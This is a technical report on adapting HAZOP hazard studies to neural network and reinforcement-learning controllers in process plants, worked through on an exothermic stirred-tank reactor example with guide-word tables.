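# Safety analysis of neural network controllers in process plants

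## Hazard studies in process plants and what a learned controller changes

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a team review in which engineers look for ways an industrial process could depart from its design. Companies use it to identify hazards in chemical plants, refineries and gas plants before building them and again when altering them. The team works through the drawings one pipe or vessel at a time and considers what would happen if a flow stopped, a temperature rose or a step came too late.

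A HAZOP depends on knowing what each part of the plant should be doing. That is easy to write down for a pump or a pipe, but much harder for a neural network controller, a function with thousands or more fitted numbers that takes in many measurements and may set several valves at once. Engineers have not settled how fully a HAZOP can assess such a controller, or which measurements and calculations must cover the rest. This problem is different from using AI to help a team write its HAZOP, which *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026) reviews.

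The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) began at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a large British chemical company. According to SCI's *Safety first* (2016), a team of three met three days a week for four months in the early 1960s to study the design of a new phenol plant. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, dates this to 1964 and adds that the original aim was to examine the steady state of a large continuous plant. A controller, however, does much of its work when the plant is not steady. H. G. Lawley published the first paper on the method in 1974. Lihou Technical & Software Services' *Hazard & Operability Studies* links its wider use to the explosion that killed 28 people at Flixborough, England, in the same year. The current international standard is IEC 61882, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the second edition of a guide first published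 in 2001.

### How a HAZOP proceeds

A typical team has five to eight members. *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), from the New South Wales Department of Planning in Australia, recommends an independent chair with HAZOP experience, the engineers responsible for the process, electrical systems and instruments, and the person who will run the plant. The team works from the piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows the lines, vessels, valves and instruments. They divide it into nodes, sections small enough for the team to state what each one should do. A node may be a length of pipe, a vessel or one step in a batch procedure.

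For each node, the designer explains the design intent, such as "carry cooling water from the supply header to the reactor jacket at a stated rate and temperature". The team combines a parameter, such as "flow", with a guide word, such as "no", to name a deviation, "no flow". The team then looks for causes, works out the consequences and lists the safeguards already in the design. If the safeguards look too weak, it records an action and the person responsible for it. It then takes the next guide word. After the last guide word, someone colours in that line on the drawing and the team moves to the next line.

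The meeting is meant to find problems, and the NSW Department of Planning advises teams to leave hard solutions for later. It also advises them to record safeguards even where no action follows, so that nobody later removes one without knowing its purpose. Start-up and shutdown need to be studied in the same way as normal operation.

The list of guide words is short, and the meanings below follow *Risk Assessment* by Haugen and Rausand and *Experimental methods in chemical engineering* by Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues (2022). The examples apply the guide words to a cooling-water line.

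| Guide word | Meaning | Example on a cooling-water line |
|---|---|---|
| No | None of the intent happens | No water reaches the jacket |
| More | Quantitative increase | Higher flow, or warmer water |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | Lower flow, or colder water |
| As well as | The intent happens, with something extra | Water carries dirt or air into the jacket |
| Part of | Only some of the intent happens | Water reaches one of two jacket sections |
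| Reverse | Logical opposite of the intent | Water runs back toward the header |
| Other than | Complete substitution | Steam enters the line instead of water |
| Early, late | Wrong clock time | Cooling starts after the reactor has heated up |
| Before, after | Wrong place in a sequence | Feed enters before cooling starts |

One possible deviation is "no flow" in the cooling line of a reactor whose reaction gives off heat. Lihou Technical & Software Services uses a very similar cooling example to distinguish the deviation, which is the absence of flow, from its causes, such as a failed pump. Other causes are a blockage, a burst pipe, an isolation valve closed in error and a control valve driven shut. In each case, heat builds up in the reactor and can start a runaway reaction, in which the rising temperature speeds up the reaction and so produces heat faster still, until the pressure bursts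 the vessel or forces its contents out.

Mocellin and colleagues assess the consequences without counting the protective systems already in the design, so the team doesn't dismiss a runaway just because there is a relief valve. The team then lists the safeguards, which are a low-flow alarm, a high-temperature trip that stops the feed, emergency cooling, and the relief valve. The action might be to add a second water supply.

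In December 2007, a reactor at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, exploded during the plant's 175th batch. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2009) attributed the explosion to a runaway reaction that probably resulted from an inadequate cooling system. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB blames cooling system flaw for T2 blast* gives the likely fault as a blocked water pipe or a failed valve. It also reports a second heat-producing reaction that began only slightly above the normal production temperature. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), the operator had a colleague call the owners about a cooling problem at 1:23 pm, and the reactor burst at 1:33, killing four people. ioMosaic's *Lessons In Chemical Process Safety* (2023) notes that the CSB found no evidence that T2 had ever performed a HAZOP.

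### Why a few words can cover a continuum

Flow is continuous, so "less flow" covers every shortfall from one percent to nearly all of it. A team does not examine each shortfall separately, and usually does not need to, because each parameter has a physical meaning that lets engineers reason about what a change in it does, and the consequences usually worsen steadily with the size of the change.

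The severity *s*(*d*) of an outcome depends on the size *d* of the deviation, which the equipment limits to a maximum of *D*. If *s* never falls as *d* grows, the highest severity between 0 and *D* is *s*(*D*), so one examination at *D* bounds the whole range. This extreme is also easy to find on a drawing, since it is a valve fully open or fully shut, or a stopped pump.

Attempts to automate HAZOP rely on the same regularity. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, describe programs that represent a plant as a network of variables joined by arrows, where the direction of a deviation in one variable determines the direction of the deviation in the next. Direction alone is not enough, and they report that only about 10 to 30 percent of the scenarios one such system produced were correct and useful, though developers of other systems claim much better results.

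Even in a conventional plant, there are exceptions in which a moderate deviation is more dangerous than an extreme one. A mixture of flammable vapour and air burns only between two concentrations, so "more air" can bring a mixture that is too rich to burn into the explosive range, and still more air can take it out the other side. Chemical engineers know about this exception in advance because they understand the physics. The procedure never guarantees a complete list of hazards, however, and Mocellin and colleagues warn that its formal structure can give a false sense of completeness.

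### The layers of control

Automatic control in a plant comes in layers. At the bottom, regulatory loops hold individual temperatures, flows and levels at their set points. Most of them use a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which computes its output *u* from the error *e*, the gap between set point and measurement:

*u* = *K*p · *e* + *K*i · ∫*e* d*t* + *K*d · d*e*/d*t*

The three terms of a PID controller respond to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, and an engineer tunes the three gains. Model predictive control uses an explicit model of the process to choose a series of moves that minimises an objective function within limits, applies the first move, and repeats the calculation at the next time step. Set-point scheduling sits above both and adjusts their targets to suit prices and demand.

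The basic process control system runs the plant in ordinary operation. A separate safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and valves, brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. The NSW Department of Planning points out that daily operation continually tests the control system, whereas the safety system acts so rarely that a fault in it can go unnoticed.

A conventional HAZOP covers the controller only briefly. In a guide-word list from Hydro Tasmania (2026), an Australian electricity company, a controller failure that opens the valve wide is one of several causes of "more flow", along with a downstream rupture and an open bypass. One line is about enough for a single PID loop, because the loop moves one valve, which has a limited range. Plants with complex computer control often add a separate study, the computer HAZOP or CHAZOP, which catches faults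 such as one failed input/output card disabling several control channels together. But a trained network can send a harmful output even when every card works and the software runs exactly as written.

### How a trained policy comes about

A policy is a rule that turns the plant's measured state into control outputs. Here the rule is a neural network, which consists of layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights.

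Engineers can train a neural network controller by imitation. They record plant states and the corresponding outputs of an existing controller or operator, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until its outputs come close to the recorded ones. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which researchers trained a policy for pH control in open photobioreactors on the behaviour of a PID controller, then fine-tuned it daily on the real equipment.

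Reinforcement learning needs no teacher. The engineer writes a cost for each time step, such as the distance from the set point plus the energy used, and the algorithm searches for the policy with the lowest expected total:

minimise E[ φ(*x*₀, *u*₀, *x*₁) + φ(*x*₁, *u*₁, *x*₂) + … ]

Here *x* is the plant state, *u* the output, φ the cost of one step and E the average over random disturbances. The algorithm tries outputs, usually in a simulator, and shifts the policy toward those that led to lower cost. Safety limits can be included as penalties or as constraints. In the standard constrained formulation, the limit applies to the expected total of violations, so a policy may meet it on average and still overheat the reactor in a particular run. Bloor and colleagues state that process plants typically need the limit to hold at every time step, during training and afterwards.

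Their survey finds such policies in batch processes such as polymerisation and crystallisation, in regulatory control, where many of them tune or supplement a PID controller, and in set-point scheduling. They are attractive partly because a trained network only has to evaluate a function, while model predictive control has to solve an optimisation problem at each step, which can be slow for strongly nonlinear processes. Most of the work is still in simulation, with a few policies on real equipment, and the survey describes a persistent gap between the two. For well-understood plants, it favours using policies to schedule set points, with proven controllers underneath. The choice of layer also matters for the hazard study, because other controllers stand between the policy and the valves only when the policy picks set points rather than moving the valves itself.

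### What no longer holds

According to *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022), HAZOP assumes that problems arise only when a system departs from its design intent. A PID loop fits this assumption well, since anyone with the three gains and the recent errors can calculate what the output should be. The cost function used to train a learned controller scores whole runs and doesn't specify the output in any one state. Two policies with the same expected cost may set the coolant valve differently at the same temperature, and nothing in the specification makes either setting a deviation. A HAZOP team considering "more cooling" therefore has no intended amount to compare it with. If a policy is trained to imitate an existing controller, that controller supplies a reference. However, the reference is only as good as the original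 controller, and fine-tuning deliberately moves the policy away from it.

The argument from the extreme fails as well. Suppose *x* is the reactor's temperature above its set point, in units of ten degrees, and *u* is the opening of the coolant valve, from 0 for shut to 1 for fully open. A network with three hidden units can compute

*u* = max(0, *x*) − 2 · max(0, *x* − 1) + 2 · max(0, *x* − 2)

A neural network controller could open a cooling valve fully at ten and thirty degrees above setpoint but shut it at twenty. A reviewer who checked only ten and thirty would miss the loss of cooling at twenty. The proportional term of a PID controller cannot do this, because a larger error always gives a larger response. Training can leave this fault in a network because it shapes the network mainly where it has data, and a well-run plant produces little data at twenty degrees above setpoint.

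Whether a control action is safe also depends on the state of the plant. Opening a coolant valve to 30 percent may be enough for a reactor at low load but too little to control it at full load. More cooling can also be the wrong response, because too much cooling while feed enters can slow the reaction and let unreacted material accumulate, which then reacts all at once when the vessel warms up. A conventional team repeats the study for a handful of operating modes, each with its own stated conditions, but a learned policy also acts in all the states between those modes.

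The network's outputs also move together. Separate PID loops can interact through the process, but each has its own calculation, and a team can usually consider one deviation at a time. A single network computes the feed rate and the coolant flow from the same internal quantities, so one misleading measurement can shift both. A feed rate near the top of its normal range and a coolant flow near the bottom of its range may each look acceptable alone, but together they may be enough to cause a runaway reaction.

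Qi and colleagues claim that machine learning makes HAZOP and its computer variants obsolete. Their own method seems to support a milder claim, since it keeps the expert team, the nodes and the guide words, and gives some of the words new meanings. Their worked example is also an underwater vehicle's vision system rather than a plant controller. A team studying a learned controller can still work through the list of prompts, but can no longer assume that a few examinations cover everything in between.

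### Why listing the cases fails

One remedy is to examine every case. This is feasible for a pipe because seven guide words and five parameters make only 35 pairs, many of which are meaningless. Crawley recommends that the team choose the sensible combinations beforehand and drop the rest.

If a policy has eight inputs and the range of each is divided into only ten levels, there are 10⁸, or 100 million, combinations (cells) to review. At one minute per cell, a team that never stopped would need about 190 years. That count covers only single steps, but harm often comes from a series of outputs. Two successive steps give 10¹⁶ ordered pairs of cells, although the physics of the plant rules most of them out. Eight inputs is also a small number, since a distillation column may have hundreds of state variables, according to Bloor and colleagues.

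A computer can easily evaluate a small network 100 million times, but the output is only a list of valve positions. To find the dangerous ones, someone has to work out how the plant, in the corresponding state, would respond to each. Testing one point per cell can also miss a state between two grid points where the controller shuts a valve, as happened between ten and thirty degrees. *RL-STPA* (2026), a hazard analysis method for policies trained by reinforcement learning, treats the policy as a black box and looks for accident scenarios by experiment. Experiments cover only the cases someone runs, so the size of the input space still matters, and it grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If each input has ten levels, every measurement that the engineers leave out of the controller makes the space ten times smaller.

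## Define what the controller may see and move, and which plant states are hazardous

Safety analysis of a neural network controller starts with a written specification of which plant variables the controller may read and change, and a list of the plant states it must never cause. The specification determines the size of the study, and the list lets the team judge the controller's outputs even when no one has specified what they should be.

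### The example reactor

A stirred tank with a heat-producing reaction is simple enough to check by hand. The version used here comes from the teaching page *Exothermic Continuous Stirred Tank Reactor*, which takes its numbers from example 2.5 of a process control textbook by Seborg, Edgar, Mellichamp and Doyle. This textbook model leaves out much of a real plant, such as the delay while the coolant changes temperature. This report adds the network and the trip. Researchers test learned controllers on similar reactors, including one with temperature limits in *PC-Gym* (2024), a collection of simulated process control problems.

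Feed containing a reactant A enters the reactor at the same rate as the mixture leaves. As A turns into product, it gives off heat, which coolant in a surrounding jacket carries away. The network sets the coolant temperature, and a separate trip acts if the reactor reaches 370 K.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feed flow | *q* | 100 L/min |
| Reactor volume | *V* | 100 L |
| Feed concentration of A | *c*f | 1 mol/L |
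| Feed temperature | *T*f | 350 K |
| Pre-exponential factor | *k*₀ | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ per min |
| Activation energy over gas constant | *E*/*R* | 8750 K |
| Heat of reaction | Δ*H* | −50,000 J/mol |
| Density times heat capacity | ρ*C*p | 239 J/(L K) |
| Heat transfer to the jacket | *UA* | 50,000 J/(min K) |
| Coolant temperature | *T*c | 300 K normally; 290 to 310 K allowed |

The first equation tracks the concentration *c* of A, and the second tracks the reactor temperature *T*:

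d*c*/d*t* = (*q*/*V*)(*c*f − *c*) − *k* · *c*

d*T*/d*t* = (*q*/*V*)(*T*f − *T*) + (−Δ*H*/ρ*C*p) · *k* · *c* + (*UA*/*V*ρ*C*p)(*T*c − *T*)

Here *k* = *k*₀ · exp(−*E*/*RT*) is the reaction rate constant, which rises steeply with temperature. With the values from the table, the equations become

d*c*/d*t* = 1 − *c* − *k* · *c*

d*T*/d*t* = (350 − *T*) + 209.2 · *k* · *c* + 2.092 · (*T*c − *T*)

The reactor normally runs at 350 K and 0.5 mol/L. At 350 K, *E*/*RT* is exactly 25 and *k* is 1.00 per minute. The concentration equation then gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the concentration is steady. In the temperature equation, the reaction adds 104.6 K per minute and the jacket removes 2.092 × 50 = 104.6 K per minute, so the temperature is steady too.

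This balance is unstable. One extra degree speeds up the reaction by about 7 percent, which adds 7.47 K per minute of heating, while the outflow and the jacket together remove only 3.09 K per minute more. For small departures δ*c* and δ*T* from the steady state, with the coolant fixed,

dδ*c*/d*t* = −2 · δ*c* − 0.0357 · δ*T*

dδ*T*/d*t* = 209.2 · δ*c* + 4.38 · δ*T*

For solutions proportional to exp(λ*t*), λ must satisfy λ² − 2.38λ − 1.29 = 0, so λ is 2.83 or −0.45 per minute. Because one root is positive, a small departure doubles about every 15 seconds. If the reactor starts one degree too hot, at 351 K and 0.5 mol/L, and the coolant stays at 300 K, it reaches the trip in a little over 40 seconds.

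With the coolant at 300 K, the equations have two other steady states, at reactor temperatures of about 324 K and just under 370 K. LearnChemE's *Multiple Steady States in a Non-Isothermal CSTR* gives the general rule that when such a reactor has three steady states, the middle one is unstable. The plant runs at the middle state because the cold one converts little of the feed and the hot one is too hot. Because the middle state is unstable, the plant constantly depends on its controller.

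### The controller specification

A specification for this reactor could be as short as the table below. The entries are examples, and a real controller would have many more inputs.

| Item | Entry for the example reactor |
|---|---|
| Inputs and their ranges | Reactor temperature, 300 to 400 K; concentration of A, 0 to 1 mol/L |
| If an instrument fails | Keep the last good reading for one interval, then switch to the fallback controller |
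| Output and its limits | Coolant temperature, 290 to 310 K |
| Fastest permitted change | No limit, because the model has no coolant delay |
| Sampling interval | 5 seconds |
| Permitted modes | Normal running only |
| Who can switch it off | The operator, at any time |
| What takes over | A proportional controller |

The analysis should specify the values that sensors send when they fail as carefully as their ranges. A broken temperature transmitter may send the bottom of its range, here 300 K, while the reactor is at 350 K. A controller that correctly warms the coolant when readings are low would then push the reactor toward a runaway.

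Inputs that the controller calculates itself also belong in the table. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (Chan, Evripidou and colleagues, 2026) studied learned controllers that start up a simulated polymerisation reactor. One used running totals of past errors as inputs. In the recorded start-ups used for training, these totals did not change while the conventional controllers were at their limits. Under the learned controller they kept accumulating, so it soon received values that its training data did not contain.

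The limits on each output determine how much harm it can do. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (Bloor et al., 2024) gives a reactor example in which the policy reads a concentration, a temperature and a volume. The policy may set the cooling jacket temperature anywhere from 290 to 450 K but the inlet flow only from 99 to 105 m³ per minute, so a reviewer would probably start with the jacket. Limits can also depend on the state of the plant, as in the paper's general formulation. If something outside the network enforces the limits, they also serve as safeguards.

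The sampling interval has to suit the plant. Chan and colleagues sample every 30 minutes during a start-up lasting 100 hours. In the example reactor, a small error grows by about a quarter in 5 seconds and fourfold in 30 seconds, so a late output may be as harmful as a wrong one.

The safety analysis should list each permitted operating mode. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) treats start-up and two grade changes, which switch a reactor from one polymer product to another, as separate control problems. OSHAcademy's *Operating Procedure Elements* adds emergency shutdown, temporary operations and the restart after an emergency shutdown. Good performance in one mode is weak evidence of good performance in another, partly because training may favour one of them. For instance, the reward in *Self-Optimizing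 Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is designed to give more weight to near-steady operation of the reactor than to the initial transient.

The main official guidance on switching off AI in a plant is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other government agencies. It recommends letting operators disable AI features and having a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual control. It also recommends that plants add the ways an AI system can fail, and the steps for bypassing it, to their existing safety procedures.

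The choice of fallback depends on the plant's dynamics. Holding the last output is a common default, but in the example reactor this would fix the coolant temperature and lead to a trip within about a minute. An operator would hardly have time to diagnose the problem, so the fallback has to be automatic. Near the steady state, a simple proportional controller is enough. It stabilises the linear equations if it lowers the coolant temperature by more than about 1.14 degrees for each degree the reactor is above 350 K. A gain of 2 leaves some margin, although the coolant temperature reaches its limit once the reactor is five degrees too hot.

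### Where the network sits

The same network can require a small study or a very large one, depending on what receives its outputs.

| Place | What the network sends | What the team has to analyse |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Recommendations to an operator | Wrong advice, and whether the operator has the time and information to reject it |
| Above conventional controllers | Set points or tuning values | The values the network may choose, and how the controllers below respond |
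| Direct control | Valve positions or equivalent outputs | Outputs in every permitted state, alone and in sequence |
| In place of an online optimiser | The moves the optimiser would have chosen | The same outputs, and their distance from the optimiser's answers |

A neural network that only advises the operator may be the safest arrangement for a slow process. But CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails. An operator who accepts every recommendation also adds little protection, so the team should ask what the operator would see if the advice were wrong.

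Placing the network above conventional controllers usually reduces the work of safety analysis. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) uses a network to choose the parameters of a batch recipe and of the PID controllers that carry it out. The network then makes far fewer decisions per batch than it would under direct control. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, 2026) similarly uses learning to find good parameters and leaves the control itself to a tuned PID controller. The parameters still need limits. If the network chose a proportional gain of 1 in the example reactor, the conventional controller would leave the reactor unstable.

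The label "set point" can also mislead. The example network sets a coolant temperature, which a lower loop in a real plant would achieve by moving a valve. This is nominally set-point control, but no other controller holds the reactor at 350 K, so the team has to study it as direct control. The distinction depends on whether some other controller keeps the plant stable when the network's output is poor.

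Direct control is already in use. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025) cites an October 2025 report by Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, that several coordinated reinforcement learning agents were running acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes training in a plant simulator, a three-phase introduction, and a link to the existing control system that kept that system's safety functions available. The specification for several agents has to cover all of them together because each agent changes the conditions the others operate under.

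CISA advises plants to limit direct control by AI without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. This is sound advice for slow processes. For the example reactor, it amounts to advising against any direct control by a network unless the automatic fallback is good enough without a human.

A network that replaces an online optimiser, such as model predictive control, only approximates the optimiser's moves and may break a limit that the optimiser would have respected. Unlike most learned controllers, however, it has a definite intended output, so engineers can run the optimiser offline for any chosen state and measure how far the network's output is from the optimiser's.

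### The list of hazardous states

A plant has a limited number of vessels, each with a maximum pressure and temperature, so these limits can be listed even though nobody can list every output of the controller. AIChE's *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* defines safe operating limits as limits on critical parameters such as temperature, pressure, level, flow and concentration, based on the equipment's design and the dynamics of the process. A site may have hundreds of them, according to Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*. That is far fewer than the 100 million combinations of inputs for an eight-input controller.

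The team works backwards from the list of hazardous states. It takes one state, such as too high a pressure in a particular vessel, and looks for the states and outputs that could lead there, instead of asking what each output might do. The team later uses the same list as the pass or fail criterion in simulations and proofs.

When pieces of equipment are connected, the lowest limit among them applies to all of them. The Louisiana Law Blog gives the example of two vessels rated at 250 and 275 psi, which have a safe upper limit somewhat below 250 psi if they belong to one circuit. A controller that can open a valve between two circuits can therefore change which limit applies, and the list should include this effect.

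A plant state can be hazardous even when every measured value is within the vessel's ratings. If the example reactor cools to its lower steady state, at 324 K, the temperature and pressure are low, but the concentration of A rises to 0.88 mol/L. If all of that A reacted without cooling, the contents would heat by 183 K, to about 508 K. The same calculation from the normal state gives 455 K. The list of hazardous states for this reactor therefore needs a limit on unreacted A as well as on temperature, even if the plant has no instrument that measures A directly.

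The list of hazardous states is only as complete as the team's knowledge of the chemistry. A list based on vessel ratings alone would have omitted the second reaction at T2 Laboratories.

### The operating envelope

The operating envelope is the region in which the network may act. It must lie inside the equipment limits and far enough from the trip settings, and the training data must provide some basis for the network's outputs there.

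*Control systems*, from the UK safety regulator HSE, assigns ordinary control to the normal operating limits and has trips act at the safe operating limits, with adequate margins between them. Many sites mix up the two kinds of limit. Chemical Processing lists the lack of separate operating and safe limits first among five common audit findings. Operating limits usually concern product quality or efficiency, according to AIChE's *Operating Limits*, so a team that copies them into the envelope may get a region that has little to do with safety.

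The margin below the trip depends on how fast the plant moves. In the uncontrolled run that began at 351 K, the reactor is at about 357 K after 30 seconds. Even if the coolant then drops instantly to 290 K and stays there, the reactor reaches 370 K. If the envelope ended just below the trip, the fallback controller would take over too late to recover the plant. An upper limit near 355 K is more realistic, and the tolerance curve, which shows how long the plant can withstand a given output error, is a better basis for setting the margin.

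However, a temperature limit alone is too crude. At 355 K, the reactor at first keeps heating even with the coldest coolant if the concentration of A is above about 0.47 mol/L.

The same difficulty affects the boundary of the training data. Engineers commonly describe coverage by the smallest and largest value of each variable, but Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020) point out in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* that industrial data rarely fill the resulting box. For example, if all the hot runs had little A, the box has no data in the corner with high temperature and much A. The convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points, gives a tighter boundary, but it can enclose holes or the gap between two clusters of data. Where the data have such gaps, Schweidtmann and colleagues train a classifier to recognise the region the data occupy. These methods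 show only where data exist, so a network may still behave badly inside the boundary.

A controller can fail when its permitted outputs extend far beyond the data, as the start-up study by Chan and colleagues shows. Their controller could set the coolant anywhere from 280 to 400 K, but all 100 recorded start-ups had stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 K, less than 4 percent of that range. Its learned part was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimated how well each possible output would turn out. When the controller picked the output with the best estimate, 13 of 15 simulated runs failed. In those 13 runs, it set the coolant to 400 K after a median of 10 hours, and the reactor temperature ran away to more than 550 K.

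With a strong penalty on uncertain estimates, none of the 15 runs failed. However, the test used only one simulator and one starting state, and the researchers tuned the penalty's strength on the same noise sequences they used for the reported results, so the result is weak evidence of how the controller would handle other disturbances. An upper limit of 345 K on the coolant temperature would have prevented the move that caused the failure, regardless of the model's estimate.

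The boundaries can also be mismatched in other ways. If the data stop at 353 K and the trip is at 370 K, the network has not been trained on the states in between, where a wrong output does the most damage. The envelope should end at 353 K, and the fallback controller should take over there. If the network was trained in a simulator without a trip, it may have learned to pass through 375 K to reach a better result, and the trip will interrupt it on the real plant. A trip set above an equipment limit is worse, because the vessel can fail before the protection acts. Plant staff have to correct that setting before anyone defines an envelope for the network.

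## Apply guide words to the controller's signals

With a specification and a list of hazardous states, the team can look for ways the controller might cause one of those states. The team applies each guide word to a parameter. On a pipe, that is usually the flow or the temperature. On a computer it could be a wire, a message or a program, and for a trained network it could also be the data or the reward used to train it. Engineers have tried most of these since the late 1980s, and what they found depended heavily on which parameter they chose.

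### From pipes to messages

The early case for studying control computers came from accidents. Jones's *Safety Overview of Computer Control for Chemical Plant* drew on about fifty incident reports that HSE had collected over a few months. About half involved software, including cases of programmers misunderstanding how the process behaves. About a third involved misunderstandings between the computer and its operators, and only ten percent came from faulty computer hardware. In 1991, HSE published Peter Andow's *Guidance on HAZOP procedures for computer-controlled plants*, which Qi and colleagues cite for the computer HAZOP, or CHAZOP.

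The name CHAZOP covers more than one method. Pumfrey's *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (1999) describes the version used at ICI, where HAZOP began, as a checklist based on the company's own incident database. ICI applied it to all new programmable controllers from 1988. It covers the whole computer installation, including questions about the power supply and control of the code. Pumfrey considers these questions too general for analysing how the computer's behaviour could cause harm. Crawley and Tyler's *HAZOP: Guide to Best Practice* (2015) uses CHAZOP to mean a full examination of a computer system, as distinct from a lighter "enhanced" HAZOP. A reviewer who finds "CHAZOP completed" in a safety file should therefore ask which method was used.

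In 1993, Burns and Pitblado proposed three linked studies: an ordinary HAZOP of the plant, a study of the computer's signals and actions, and a study of human errors. For the computer, they used the guide words "no", "more", "less" and "wrong". Pumfrey objects that their paper does not make clear whether the signals are those inside the computer or those between it and the plant. The distinction matters for a neural network because it has a few signals at its boundary and thousands inside.

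Broomfield (1997) criticises such adaptations more broadly in *The Integration of Hazard Evaluation Procedures and Requirements Engineering*. HAZOP grew out of method study, a technique for improving industrial work in which the analyst selects the work, records how people do it, and then examines it. Broomfield argues that those who adapted HAZOP to software concentrated on new guide words for the examination and did too little to choose the right level of detail and model the system well.

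Pumfrey's own method, Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), is clearer about its subject. The node is an information flow, such as a temperature reading on its way to a controller. Each transmission should deliver a certain value at a certain time, and it can fail in five ways:

- omission, when nothing arrives
- commission, when something arrives that should not have
- early
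- late
- value, when the content is wrong

Pumfrey settled on this short list after trying a longer table that gave every combination of data type and communication protocol its own guide words. A team of five used the table on an aircraft subsystem and completed seven information flows in two days, partly because they kept revising it. They did confirm a suspected hazard that was missing from the earlier analysis. Afterwards they said they would have preferred a few general prompts, and Pumfrey dropped the table.

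In SHARD, Pumfrey gives extra prompts for every failure except "value", because wrong values depend too much on the application. The prompts for "omission", for example, cover one missing message, several in a row and every third one. The lack of prompts for "value" is tolerable for a system that mostly exchanges commands and status messages, but it matters for learned controllers. A policy with continuous outputs can send a number on time at every interval, and most of its dangerous failures will be wrong numbers.

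The old process words are better at this, since "more", "less" and "reverse" divide wrong values by size and direction. Neither list covers a pattern over time very well. SHARD treats a series of faulty messages as separate events, but in an oscillating output each value may be acceptable alone. A team can add guide words for such cases, which the first edition of the IEC standard permits if the team chooses them before the examination starts.

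### Guide words for a continuous policy

The table below combines the process words with SHARD's timing words and adds "oscillating" and "too fast". The causes are examples, and most could appear in several rows.

| Guide word | What the controller does | What happens in the plant | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Output freezes or never arrives | A valve stays put while the temperature climbs | Sensor: a transmitter sticks at a plausible value |
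| More | Moves the right way, but too far | Overcooling lets unreacted feed build up | Training data: the simulator understates heat transfer |
| Less | Moves the right way, but not far enough | The temperature keeps rising | Drift: the jacket has fouled since training |
| Reverse | Responds with the wrong sign | Coolant warms as the reactor heats up | Training data: few examples of hot states |
| Early | Acts before the plant is ready | Feed enters a reactor too cold to consume it | Reward: a bonus for short start-ups |
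| Late | Acts after the disturbance has grown | Cooling arrives once the reaction has sped up | Training data: the simulator has no coolant delay |
| Part of | Moves only one of several coordinated outputs | Feed rises, but coolant flow does not | Reward: a heavy charge for coolant use |
| As well as | Adds a movement nobody needs | Cooling increases, and a vent opens too | Training data: operators always did both together |
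| Other than | Responds to the wrong variable | Cooling follows the weather instead of the reactor | Training data: two measurements always moved together |
| Oscillating | Swings around a suitable value | Valves wear, and later units receive an unsteady flow | Reward: no cost for moving the valve |
| Too fast | Reaches a suitable value too abruptly | Pressure surges or thermal shock | Training data: simulated valves jump instantly |

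"More" and "less" can be ambiguous. The example network sets a coolant temperature, so "more" output means less cooling. If one person is thinking of the signal and another of the heat removed, they will agree on a row that they understand in opposite ways. Pumfrey similarly advises against recording a bare guide word, because later readers may interpret it differently. The worksheet entry should read "coolant at 310 K instead of 300 K".

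Someone also has to supply the "instead of". The reward does not, but for a simple plant the physics can provide a reference. In the example reactor, the temperature is momentarily steady when the coolant is at

*T*hold = *T* − (350 − *T* + 209.2 · *k* · *c*) / 2.092

Coolant warmer than the holding temperature heats the reactor, and colder coolant cools it. The holding temperature is 300 K when the reactor is at 350 K and 0.5 mol/L, but 293 K when it is at 352 K and 0.52 mol/L. The team can therefore tell whether an output heats or cools the reactor in a given state. For a larger plant, a simulator or the fallback controller would have to provide the comparison, and either would have its own errors.

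The reference can also change while the network stays the same. If fouling reduces the jacket's heat transfer by a tenth, the reactor at 350 K needs coolant at about 294 K. The network still requests the 300 K it learned on a clean jacket, which is now "less cooling".

### Where to apply them

The easiest place to apply the guide words is the ordinary plant HAZOP. The team keeps its pipes and vessels as nodes and adds the network to the list of causes. Under "less cooling" in the jacket, the team lists "network sets the coolant too warm" alongside a failed pump and a blocked line. This takes minutes in a study that the plant needs anyway, and the consequences and safeguards are easiest to see there. It doesn't show when the network might make such an error, so the team has to assume that it could happen in any state and check that the safeguards are good enough. That may be enough for a small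 plant with a fast, independent trip.

Applying the words to the controller's inputs and outputs takes more work. The example controller has two inputs and one output, so eleven guide words give 33 combinations. A controller with eight inputs and three outputs has 121, not counting different plant states.

Pumfrey gives one of the few figures for the effort involved. Two analysts spent about 300 person-hours applying SHARD to a car's computer-assisted braking system, and recorded 73 deviations on nine information flows. That is roughly four hours per deviation, though they had to repeat much of the work as the design changed. At the same rate, the example reactor would take about 135 person-hours. That estimate is probably too high for such a small system, but it suggests that a real controller needs weeks of work.

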